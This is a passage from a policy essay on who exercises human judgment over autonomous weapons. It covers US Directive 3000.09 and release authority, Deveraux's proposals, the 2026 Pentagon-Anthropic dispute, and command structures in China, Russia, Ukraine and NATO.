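In a driving study that ARI cites for its figures, Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the positions of the cars. Accuracy about position stopped improving somewhere between seven and 12 seconds, but judgments of the cars' speed were still improving at 20. If these results apply to targeting at all, they support a longer minimum, at least when the approver needs to know what something is doing as well as where it is.

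Military critics can object that an enemy without such a rule will shoot first. The exemption for defensive systems answers much of this objection, and a five-second delay rarely matters when the target is a parked lorry. Radio jamming is a bigger problem, because no one has a decision window once a drone loses its link. ARI calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy. Commanders who expect jamming would need a waiver for nearly every mission. The rule would then be mainly a reporting requirement, which might still be useful because someone would have to write down the reasons for each exception.

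The best feature of the proposal's five-second minimum is that anyone with access to the system can time it, which nobody can do with "appropriate" judgment. But the five seconds should count only the time the operator spends on that target, not the time since its alert opened. If ten alerts open together and their countdowns run at the same time, every target meets the legal minimum after five seconds, but the operator has had an average of half a second for each. A workload limit would avoid this. If each recommendation takes five minutes to review, an army that receives 100 an hour needs at least nine full-time approvers. If it has only three, it should show them no more than 36 an hour in total.

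The right amount of time would differ between a strike on a tank in open country and one on a man at home with his family. The Cove's article suggests that the operator use the time to state the recommendation, its confidence score, which model produced it and where the data came from, and that the commander repeat each point before authorising the strike. The legal officer would then ask what the commander would want to know if there were ten more seconds.

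## Who approves an autonomous weapon and who may release it

A minimum review time helps only if somebody reviews each target. Nobody has to do that with an autonomous weapon system, so human judgment must come earlier, when officials approve the weapon for service or when a commander orders its use. "Release authority" is the military term for the power to order the use of a particular type of weapon. American policy covers approval in detail but contains very little about release.

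### The judgment standard

The main U.S. rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This rule governs design, so a weapon complies if it allows people to exercise judgment, whether or not they do. Other provisions require the services to certify that training prepares operators to exercise this judgment, and require anyone who authorises or operates the weapon to do so with "appropriate care". But no provision specifies which commander must make which judgment, or when.

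The directive does not define "appropriate" either. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile needs different rules from a drone looking for one man in a town. But an officer with a particular plan cannot look up whether it meets the standard.

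The most concrete requirement is that a weapon complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. An armed vehicle that went past its limits because nobody answered, as the ambulance does in Hepworth and colleagues' story, would break this rule.

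The rule keeps the machine within limits that a person has chosen, but it doesn't restrict how wide those limits can be. The forty munitions at the river, with their two-kilometre box and six-hour window, could satisfy it. So could munitions that searched a whole province for a month, if the commander intended that.

### The senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need two approvals, each from three of the most senior officials in the Pentagon. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Formal development starts fairly late, usually after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do a good deal of work before they need the first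 approval.

Before development, the three officials mostly check designs and plans. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon will stay within its limits of time and area, that its design and intended use account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check test results, which must show that the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

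An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". This matters little for a missile that gets new software every few years, but if a drone's image recognition gets new training data every month, someone has to decide which updates are substantial, and a long series of small updates might never trigger a review.

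Outsiders cannot see how strictly the officials apply these tests. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to Just Security, the directive implies that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and there are no known reports to the contrary. But the directive allows such weapons if three officials approve them, and the officials could have approved one without telling the public. The 2023 revision added no major new limits on development, Breaking Defense reported at the time.

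The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need", at the request of any of the reviewing officials. Congress has since passed a section on the notification of these waivers, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### Weapons that skip the review

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

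- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

Apart from the semi-autonomous weapons, the exempt weapons may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but equipment can have people in it. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado aircraft with two men aboard after its computer misclassified the plane as a missile. A new system built like Patriot, guarding a base in automatic mode under an operator's supervision, would probably qualify for the exemption and enter service without the extra scrutiny, even though this type of weapon has the best-documented history of killing friendly airmen.

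The reasons for the exemption are that crews have used such systems for decades, missiles leave no time for deliberation, and the weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews. But the exemption depends on what a weapon is for, regardless of how often it makes mistakes.

The exemptions also limit commanders in the field. The four-star combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon for a purpose outside the list without specific approval from the senior officials. Without that approval, a unit could not move an automatic gun from guarding an airbase to a roadside and let it fire at any lorry it classified as hostile. This is the directive's firmest rule about use, and it restricts the weapon's purpose without specifying the rank of the person using it.

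### The missing rank

Applied to the river battle, the directive divides the decisions like this:

| Decision about the munitions | Who makes it, under the directive |
|---|---|
| Whether to develop them | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman |
| Whether to field them | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman |
| Whether the operators have enough training | The service that trains them |
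| Whether to release forty of them this morning | Not stated |
| How large the box is and how long the window lasts | Not stated |
| Whether to stop early if the last battalion is safe | Not stated |

Under the American rules of engagement (ROE), a commander may generally use any lawful weapon that no superior has restricted. Once the munitions have passed the review, a captain may therefore be able to release them without asking anyone, even as the most junior officer present, unless an order reserves the decision. The weapon itself must be approved three or four levels above the highest general in the battle.

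Leaving the rank unspecified may be sensible, because no single rank would suit both a destroyer and an infantry company, and rules of engagement can set the level for each operation. As a result, the rules on who may release an autonomous weapon are mostly in documents that the public cannot read.

### Four pillars

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph that does not represent official policy, Brennan Deveraux (2026) thinks the Pentagon should fill this gap. Deveraux complains that the directive offers almost no guidance on how to use the weapons beyond the word "appropriate", which appears nearly two dozen times. The monograph proposes rules under the headings of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

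Certification would work like an existing Army course for soldiers who direct fire, with classroom study and simulated missions. Graduates would have a skill code on their records, and one organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be responsible for the doctrine and training. This would help with the problem Hawley found at the Patriot batteries, where training had not kept up with the machines.

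Deveraux warns against reserving release authority for the defense secretary or a four-star commander, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one. Deveraux argues instead that the authority should vary by theatre and type of weapon. A joint task force or a division might control the most controversial systems, those operating deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release the less controversial ones.

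His models include the Army Tactical Missile System, a long-range missile, and scatterable mines, which artillery or aircraft can spread over an area and which later destroy themselves. The mines are the more useful comparison. The Army's mine-warfare manual traditionally let commanders delegate their release to brigades if the mines stayed live for more than a day, and to battalions if they lasted a day or less. That rule ties rank to how long nobody can reconsider the decision, and it would be easy to apply to loitering munitions. Whether a weapon is "controversial" is a poorer guide to who should release it, since a weapon hunting radars deep in an empty desert may be less dangerous to civilians than one searching for lorries just beyond the front line.

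The restrictions would come mainly from a checklist that staffs complete for each mission. It would cover flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may go without human contact, which targets it may attack in each phase, and why the unit needs an autonomous weapon. Deveraux considers allowing attacks only on targets that are hard to confuse with anything civilian, such as tracked vehicles and air defences, but rejects this because it would make the weapons much less useful. He prefers to list forbidden actions and leave the rest to commanders, which is close to how commanders treat human subordinates under mission command.

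Accountability would mean compulsory reports and investigations after an unintended engagement, and possibly a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety. Trainers and developers would receive the findings as well as the commander. This modest proposal could save lives, given that test warnings about Patriot never reached its operators.

Under the directive, a weapon that needs new guidance and cannot get it only has to end the engagement. Deveraux overstates this rule when he writes that such a weapon must destroy itself or return to base. As the directive is worded, a munition that has lost contact may keep attacking while it is still within its permitted area and time window.

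### Is planning enough?

The monograph's most important claim is that planning can itself satisfy the judgment standard. Deveraux argues that if a trained and certified staff has properly planned a lawful attack, the commander has exercised the judgment needed to launch the weapon, and nobody has to exercise it again before impact.

He builds on principles that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, published in 2021. Work also found the directive too vague about the link between a decision to use an autonomous weapon and what the weapon then does. According to the passages Deveraux quotes, Work considered the standard met when the use of the weapon follows directly from a person's deliberate choice to make a lawful attack. He thought direct human control over every part of an engagement would be impractical and unduly burdensome in combat.

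Work's and Deveraux's positions are close, but Work's test depends on a decision and Deveraux's on a process. The two tests give the same result in a good headquarters, but in a bad one a staff can complete every step without anybody seriously considering whether to attack. In Gaza, Israel's written procedure did not prevent the 20-second checks that one officer described. A certified staff with forty missions to plan before dawn could rush through Deveraux's checklist in the same way.

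The directive's text gives the claim some support. Before development, the senior officials must verify that a weapon's design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". This wording suggests that some of the judgment is meant to happen during planning, but the directive does not state that planning is sufficient.

Deveraux weakens his case by also arguing that people always control autonomous weapons, because people design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. He wants to redefine the loop to include all of these decisions, but every weapon would then count as under human control, so meeting that standard would prove nothing. His checklist and certification are much better tests because a staff can fail them.

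Critics who want human judgment closer to the attack point to facts that a plan cannot contain. Leonard Kahn, a philosopher quoted in the monograph, argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and doubts that machines will recognise people who are retreating, surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that even telling combatants from civilians would not be enough, because whether a target is legitimate depends on context, often political context.

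Deveraux replies that programs could learn the typical signs of a fighter, such as a weapon or a uniform, and that technology will probably handle surrender eventually too. The first part is plausible, and recognition software has improved quickly. But this reply concerns what the machine can do. If a man puts down his rifle after the staff has finished its plan, either the machine judges what that means or nobody does, however good the plan was. Deveraux's other reply, that forces don't have to use these weapons against people on foot, is stronger. Sparrow accepts that being unable to recognise surrender would not rule out the weapons in roles where the question seldom or never arises.

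How long a plan stays accurate therefore matters more than how thorough it was. Suppose, as an invented example, that each hour there is an independent 5% chance that civilians will come onto the river road. If the munitions strike within 20 minutes of the commander's last look, the chance that civilians have arrived is about 2%. Over the full six hours, it is about 26%. For an enemy radar on a fenced hilltop, the chance might stay near zero all day.

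Planning is probably enough for the radar. For the road, somebody should check again periodically, and the munitions should stop if nobody does. Deveraux's checklist already has a line for this, on how long a weapon may operate without human contact. That time should be shorter when the facts are more likely to change.

### The overdue revision

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so outsiders cannot tell what has changed. Some of the policy may stay secret, because the memorandum also promised a classified annex.

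The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states that, under the updated directive, the AI systems the Pentagon adopts should "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a succession of properly designated individuals who exercise authority, direction and control. The memorandum does not mention human judgment.

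The two ideas are different, because a weapon that does exactly what a general ordered yesterday respects the chain of command even if nobody has thought about the target since. A revision could add the new language and keep the old standard, or it could treat an authorised order as sufficient judgment, which would be very close to Deveraux's position.

In another respect the memorandum could be stricter than the 2023 text. It requires all AI adopted for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. No one can monitor or correct a munition whose radio link has failed. Taken literally, the definition would rule out much of what makes autonomous weapons attractive, so officials will probably read it more loosely.

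Some members of Congress worry about the pressure for a fast revision. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from AI targeting recommendations. He also warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, and that this gives an enemy a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

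NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports an official's claim that, under the current directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets, so the claim is true only if the person who switched on the weapon counts as being "in the loop".

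Michael Horowitz, whose experiment on automation bias appears above, worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate's defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would make the phrase law without clarifying it.

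The House Armed Services Committee's version might change more. It would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive does not currently cover software that only recommends targets. NOTUS reported that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The directive would not have required anyone to check that label, because its reviews apply to weapons. An extended directive could require tests of the software and its data, though human planners can also err when they rely on outdated data.

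### May a supplier set limits?

All the possible decision-makers discussed so far work for the government. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over whether a supplier may restrict what the military does with its product.

In January, under Hegseth, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but argued that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. In February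 and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and the dispute went to court.

The dispute was more about what the Pentagon would be allowed to do than what it was doing, because it was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Both sides had reasonable arguments. In the Pentagon's favor, voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and soldiers could die if a contract dispute cut off a brigade's software during a battle. In Anthropic's favor, the company knows its model's weaknesses better than the Pentagon does. Amodei's stated objection was about reliability, which the Pentagon's own reviewers are also supposed to establish before they approve a weapon.

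A commander who knows in advance that a contract excludes one kind of weapon can use another supplier's model for it, but cannot plan around a company that might switch its model off. NSPM-11 deals mainly with this power to interfere later. It requires the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without official knowledge and approval. The "any lawful use" policy also removes the limits known in advance.

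The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to the White House.

A supplier that loses its veto still has influence, because whoever trains a model affects which vehicles it recognises and which targets it ranks highest, whatever the contract says. Without the veto, the remaining limits on use come from the law of war, other legislation, the directive and the rules of engagement. The executive branch can rewrite the directive and the rules of engagement by itself.

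### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is also creating a headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, that could change who writes the rules for release. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military, drone operations*, reported Hegseth's announcement on September 30. A four-star officer will lead the command, which is due to start work by October 2027 with "service-like authorities". Each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

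Services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands fight with them. US Special Operations Command does both, so Directive 3000.09 gives it the same duties as the services. It certifies its own operators and submits its own weapons for senior review. The new command would presumably want the same arrangement. It could then become the single owner of doctrine and training that Deveraux asks for, and it would be the obvious body to write his rules on release.

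Nothing announced so far gives the command the power to approve strikes. Hegseth promised to move "decisions and dollars", in Vincent's paraphrase, closer to frontline units, but he was talking about buying and adapting equipment. With software, adapting equipment may soon be hard to separate from deciding what to strike. A frontline team that changes a drone's recognition model between missions also changes what the drone will attack. The team may have to decide by itself whether the change is substantial enough for a new senior review, and a headquarters whose purpose is speed would have little incentive to conclude that it is.

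The legal basis for the Autonomous Warfare Command is unfinished. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memorandum that sets deadlines of December 31 for consulting Congress about the command's powers and January 7 for nominating its commander. If Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary could make or reverse such a delegation quickly.

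### Britain, Australia and NATO

America's closest allies use similar words with different emphases. A British Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024, which The Cove's article compares with the American directive, calls for "appropriate human oversight". A 2022 British policy statement required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Oversight suggests watching a machine and stepping in if necessary, while judgment suggests making a decision. An operator who supervises forty munitions on a screen is exercising oversight, but might have no part in deciding whether to attack any of the vehicles.

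NATO's 2021 AI strategy states that members will develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, use almost the same phrase but apply it to the department's personnel. The NATO strategy adds that clear human responsibility must apply but does not specify whose. An alliance of 32 countries probably could not have agreed on which rank should be responsible, and each member keeps its own rules of engagement anyway.

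Australia has no equivalent phrase for its officers to apply. It told the expert group in Geneva in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control", a series of checks from design and legal review to training and orders in battle. This resembles Deveraux's view that judgment is spread over the whole process. It also has the same weakness, because every check can work as intended without anyone looking at the place where the weapon will strike. The Cove's article offers draft procedures for individual units because formal Australian doctrine does not yet provide them.

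None of these policies specifies the level of command at which someone must exercise judgment. In a coalition, that can matter more than the choice between "judgment" and "oversight". If an Australian battalion borrows American munitions, the Pentagon's senior review will have covered the weapon and the training designed for it, but the American services' certificates apply to American operators. The Australian commander would need to know who in the battalion may release the munitions, how long that authority lasts, and whether the adjacent American brigade has reserved the decision for a colonel. Host governments have a similar interest in being informed. Gallego asked Hegseth whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how regularly.

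## Command and AI in China, Russia and Ukraine

American, British and Australian policies do not specify which commander must exercise judgment over an autonomous weapon, but they are written on the assumption that every unit has one commander. A Chinese regiment has two leaders of equal standing, and a party committee makes the regiment's main decisions. In Ukraine, drone crews on both sides of the front have often developed their own methods and received official approval later.

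### Two leaders and a committee

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, and party bodies share in its command. Yuhan Lim describes this system in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026). Every regiment and larger formation has a party committee, and a standing committee of five or six of its members decides the unit's "major issues", including military ones. The military commander and the political commissar, a uniformed officer responsible for party discipline and education, are equals, though the commissar usually serves as the committee's secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. The commander carries out the military part of the committee's decisions and the commissar the political part. The commissar also gives the commander's superior an opinion on the commander's performance, so the commander would probably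 be unwise to ignore the commissar on tactics.

In an emergency the commander may decide alone and report to the committee afterwards. Lim considers the definition of an emergency ambiguous. Striking a rocket launcher that may drive away in 20 minutes would presumably qualify. A plan to cover a river crossing with forty autonomous munitions the next morning might not. In that case, half a dozen people would share the decision. It is unclear whether releasing such weapons counts as a "major issue".

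Commissars do not always restrain commanders. Some scholars argue that commanders dominate in practice because they and their subordinates outnumber the political officers on the committees, though Lim finds the evidence uncertain. Commissars have also led in combat themselves. During a clash with Vietnam in 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from the captain and directed the battle. Since 2018, naval commissars have been eligible to serve as "mission commanders".

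### The five incapables

Since 2015 Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, have complained publicly that some officers cannot do five basic parts of their job. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, lists these "five incapables":

- judging a situation;
- understanding what higher authorities intend;
- making operational decisions;
- deploying troops;
- dealing with the unexpected.

Mission command depends on all five. The PLA responded by running more realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces and training junior commanders in decision-making. Its own commentators still say the problem is not fully resolved, but Kania warns against dismissing a decade of progress.

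Wirth (2025) writes in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* that Chinese military doctrine prescribes a form of mission command, but that Xi's centralisation and insistence on party discipline work against it. In November 2024 the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published an article headed "Giving full play to the subjective initiative of frontline commanders". It has also carried a debate about "battlefield execution", the ability of frontline commanders to put a superior's intent into practice. In *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, Tang reads this debate as a sign that senior officers worry about how to balance commanders' autonomy with political control.

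Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, expect China to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future US-China Conflict*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) describe "skip-echelon command", in which senior commanders bypass the headquarters below them and give orders directly to a lower unit. They also warn that micromanagement may leave frontline units with "autonomy in name only". According to Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), mission command has appeared in special forces and on warships in distant waters, where close supervision would be difficult anyway. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the outlet that some units were trying it in exercises, but that it was unclear how far it had spread.

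Kania's doctoral dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, takes a more favourable view, arguing that the Chinese system can be centrally controlled and still encourage initiative within limits, and that leaders adjust the balance according to the risks and benefits. This is plausible, since a government could let a submarine captain choose a route but reserve every decision to launch a missile for itself. But a foreign diplomat asking who would release an autonomous drone would then need a separate answer for each kind of mission.

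### What Chinese officers write about AI

Some Chinese military writers on AI promise that a human commander will always decide. Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for this promise and found it in 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so writers on the subject were only slightly more likely to make the promise than before. They usually argue that only a human can bear responsibility for war. They rarely mention the party when making the promise, and arguments about operations outnumber arguments about party control by more than 20 to one.

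The other message is that machines should handle most of the steps between finding a target and hitting it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 Chinese military articles from January 2024 to July 2025. In one, two writers from an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, propose an "order-dispatch model". Under this model, a list of targets goes out in real time, with no weapons assigned in advance. Software compares the available weapons and the damage each would do, then assigns the strikes, "autonomously closing the kill chain".

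Both messages can be true if a commander approves the list and software handles everything after that. But whoever controls the list, perhaps someone at a theatre headquarters, would then effectively make the decision, and the headquarters between that level and the missile launcher would lose most of their influence over it. Software would in effect be carrying out skip-echelon command. Generals who believe that many of their colonels cannot judge a situation might consider this an advantage.

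Chinese authors know that approval can become a formality. Some warn of "information cocoons", in which officers overlook any explanation that the system does not show them. One instructor at an army command college argues that users need to learn AI's limits and set up clear lines of accountability. But Kania finds the Chinese discussion more pragmatic than American and NATO debates. It has tended to focus on which mix of humans and machines works best, rather than treating traditional human control as an absolute requirement.

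Whether AI tightens central control or encourages local initiative depends mostly on who receives its output. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of procurement requests, found that the PLA wanted decision-support systems for both strategic decisions and tactical ones such as targeting. CW Pakistan, a trade publication, reported on a March 2026 Chinese paper about a language-model tool, built into a battalion command platform, that picks out important information and shows the commander tactical gaps. A battalion commander with this tool could make more decisions without asking for help. But if regimental officers see the same screen, they can also question why the battalion has not closed a gap.

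The case for expecting tighter control rests on distrust of officers. Lim describes a purge that by August 2026 had reduced the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, from seven members to two: Xi and a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption among senior officers persists, China's leaders could use AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal ones. Lim found almost no support for this idea in the *PLA Daily*, but what the institution is willing to print there doesn't show what Xi intends.

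If Xi does try it, the purges may spoil the data. An officer whose superiors have disappeared has good reason to report that his unit is ready when it isn't, and planning software would use the false report as if it were true. Lim notes that disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Software that recognises ships in radar images is much less exposed to this problem because it doesn't rely on officers' reports. The risk is therefore greatest for systems meant to help the centre manage without officers it doesn't trust.

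There is still little public evidence of how Chinese units use AI. Wang and colleagues found many reports of its use in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussions of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, but a test does not show who would authorise such a swarm in a war. Small Wars Journal's *Technology vs Mission Command* (2026) notes that writing on the PLA's small-unit tactics is also limited. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little wartime practice to compare with its doctrine.

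### Russia: drills, improvisation and takeover

Russia has a great deal of recent practice. In 2016 Lester Grau and Charles Bartles, two analysts at a US Army research office, described a system in which senior headquarters do most of the planning and battalions carry out a limited set of well-rehearsed drills. Staffs use tables and formulas for calculations such as how many shells a target requires. A battalion commander shows initiative mainly by choosing and combining drills. The system lets staffs predict what a battalion will do and requires fewer experienced junior officers, so it is less foolish than Western accounts sometimes suggest. It also suits machines, because translating a drill into machine settings loses less than translating a commander's purpose.

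The system worked badly in the first months of the 2022 invasion, when units got stuck and several generals died after going to the front to sort out the problems. Russian forces then adapted, partly through the initiative of lower-level units and volunteers. Drone crews learned to pass targets straight to gun batteries instead of waiting for requests to move through headquarters. Volunteers bought commercial drones for the front, and some regiments built drone units that weren't in any official table of organisation.

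Moscow could still shut such experiments down. In September 2024 two well-known Russian drone operators died near Pokrovsk after their regiment's commander broke up their drone unit and sent them on an infantry assault. They had recorded a video criticising their superiors, and the public outcry led the defence minister to order an inquiry. Meanwhile, Moscow was taking over what worked. In August 2024 it set up Rubikon, a centre that fields its own drone teams and trains other units, and in November 2025 it announced a separate branch for unmanned systems. A drone crew's freedom in the Russian army depends heavily on its current superior and can end with one order.

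Autonomy in Russia's strike drones varies. The operator of a Lancet, a widely used loitering munition, finds the target on a video feed, and later versions can lock onto it and follow it by themselves in the last part of the flight. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a newer drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets without an operator, using an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer. If so, the V2U is an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. Wreckage can show which parts a drone contains, and perhaps what its software is able to do, but not how often the crew let the software choose targets or which officer permitted it.

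Wang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most drones in the war still had a human pilot. One reason is that armies do not always need autonomy to overcome jamming. Both sides also fly drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands that jammers cannot block. The cable limits range and can snag, but the pilot can change course or break off the attack until impact.

### Ukraine: buying, adapting and releasing

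*What is mission command?* (The Economist, July 2022) credited mission command with part of Ukraine's advantage over a larger enemy. Ukrainian officers have not always found this description accurate. In May 2025 a battalion commander in the 47th Mechanised Brigade asked to resign and complained publicly about the "stupid" tasks his superiors were giving him. Ukrainian headquarters have generally given drone units more freedom than infantry, and an army that trusts sergeants to choose targets may still not trust colonels to decide whether to abandon a village.

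Brigades get drones from the defence ministry and volunteers, and buy others with their own budgets. The ministry has a procedure for approving new models, but engineers in brigade workshops also change radios, cameras, warheads and software, sometimes within days of encountering a new kind of jamming. These engineers may therefore decide how a drone behaves after it loses contact. The American directive would require formal testing of such a change and, in some cases, a new senior review.

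Automatic terminal guidance is the most common form of autonomy. It works in four steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by video.
2. Before jamming or low ground cuts the signal, the pilot marks a vehicle or position on the screen.
3. Software stores the target's appearance and keeps it in the middle of the picture.
4. The drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself, whether or not the pilot can still see anything.

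In a March 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar reported that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A unit would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of about seven. Because a person has picked the target, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous under the American definition, and the pilot has usually made that judgment only seconds before impact. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

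The authority to attack is usually held close to the front. In the small crews that Bondar and Mande describe, the commander may be in a company or battalion command post, watching the same video as the pilot. Crews also go on "free hunts", in which they have standing permission to attack enemy targets in an assigned area, and the pilot may in effect decide whether to attack.

The government in Kyiv influences these decisions without making them. Under a scheme that expanded in 2025, units upload video of their attacks, earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on drones in an online market called Brave1. Early that year, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a dead Russian soldier six, according to news reports. The government later doubled the reward for killing a soldier. A crew with one drone left and two possible targets has some reason to consider how many points each is worth.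 By changing the point values, officials may change which target the crew attacks without changing its orders or taking away its authority to choose.

Ukraine handles long-range attacks very differently. In June 2025 its security service smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and attacked several bomber bases. The service said it had planned the operation for a year and a half, and that its head had supervised it personally and reported to President Zelensky. It also said software took over some of the drones when they lost their signal. The guidance problem was much the same as at the front, but some of the most senior people in the state made the decision to attack.

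### The same doctrine in different headquarters

Western forces also differ from their doctrine, and from one another. NATO made mission command its overarching philosophy in 2022. For *Multinational Mission Command*, Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 33 of the alliance's senior leaders about the gap between written doctrine and practice, to find out what had changed since then. They found that NATO commanders lack some of the means that, according to earlier research, help national armies put mission command into effect. They recommend basic steps: making sure people read and discuss the doctrine, designing exercises in which officers can take sensible risks, and using simple language. If NATO needs this advice, it should not assume that Danes and Americans understand "appropriate levels of judgment" in the same way. Because the interviewees were senior leaders, the study is better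 evidence about headquarters than about platoons.

From fieldwork inside one NATO headquarters, Sjøgren (2025) reports in *Entering the war machine* that standard procedures meant to help nations work together could keep staff officers busy "feeding the beast" with documents instead of thinking of new ideas. Software that drafts plans or ranks targets would fit easily into such a routine, and each officer might assume that someone else was exercising judgment.

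Similar problems appear within single armies. Nilsson (2021), in *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, surveyed Swedish Army officers and concluded that practising mission command was "far from straightforward". A 2026 article in a Swedish military journal, *De fantasilösas sista tillflykt* ("The last refuge of the unimaginative"), compares Sweden, Norway and the United States and finds that established habits often matter more than written guidance. The US Navy and Air Force formally adopted mission command only in recent years. Kikuchi, in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, attributes the change partly to fear that China would attack American command links. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues argue that a Chinese army that delegated more would be harder for the United States to paralyse. Both sides therefore have a reason to delegate decisions to people or machines that can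 keep operating when the links fail.

### Who "a commander" would be

Suppose all these forces promised that "a commander" would exercise judgment before an autonomous weapon attacked. Each could point to somebody, but they would be pointing at very different people:

| Situation | Who could count as "a commander" | What they would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese planned attack | A theatre headquarters, or a regiment's commander acting for its party committee | The plan, and reports from below |
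| Chinese emergency | The unit's military commander alone | The local situation, minutes old |
| Russian drone team | The headquarters that assigns its area, or the team's leader | A map, or live video |
| Ukrainian frontline drone | An officer watching the feed, or the head of a crew on a free hunt | Live video until the link drops |
| Ukrainian long-range raid | The head of the security service | Months of planning, little about the final minutes |
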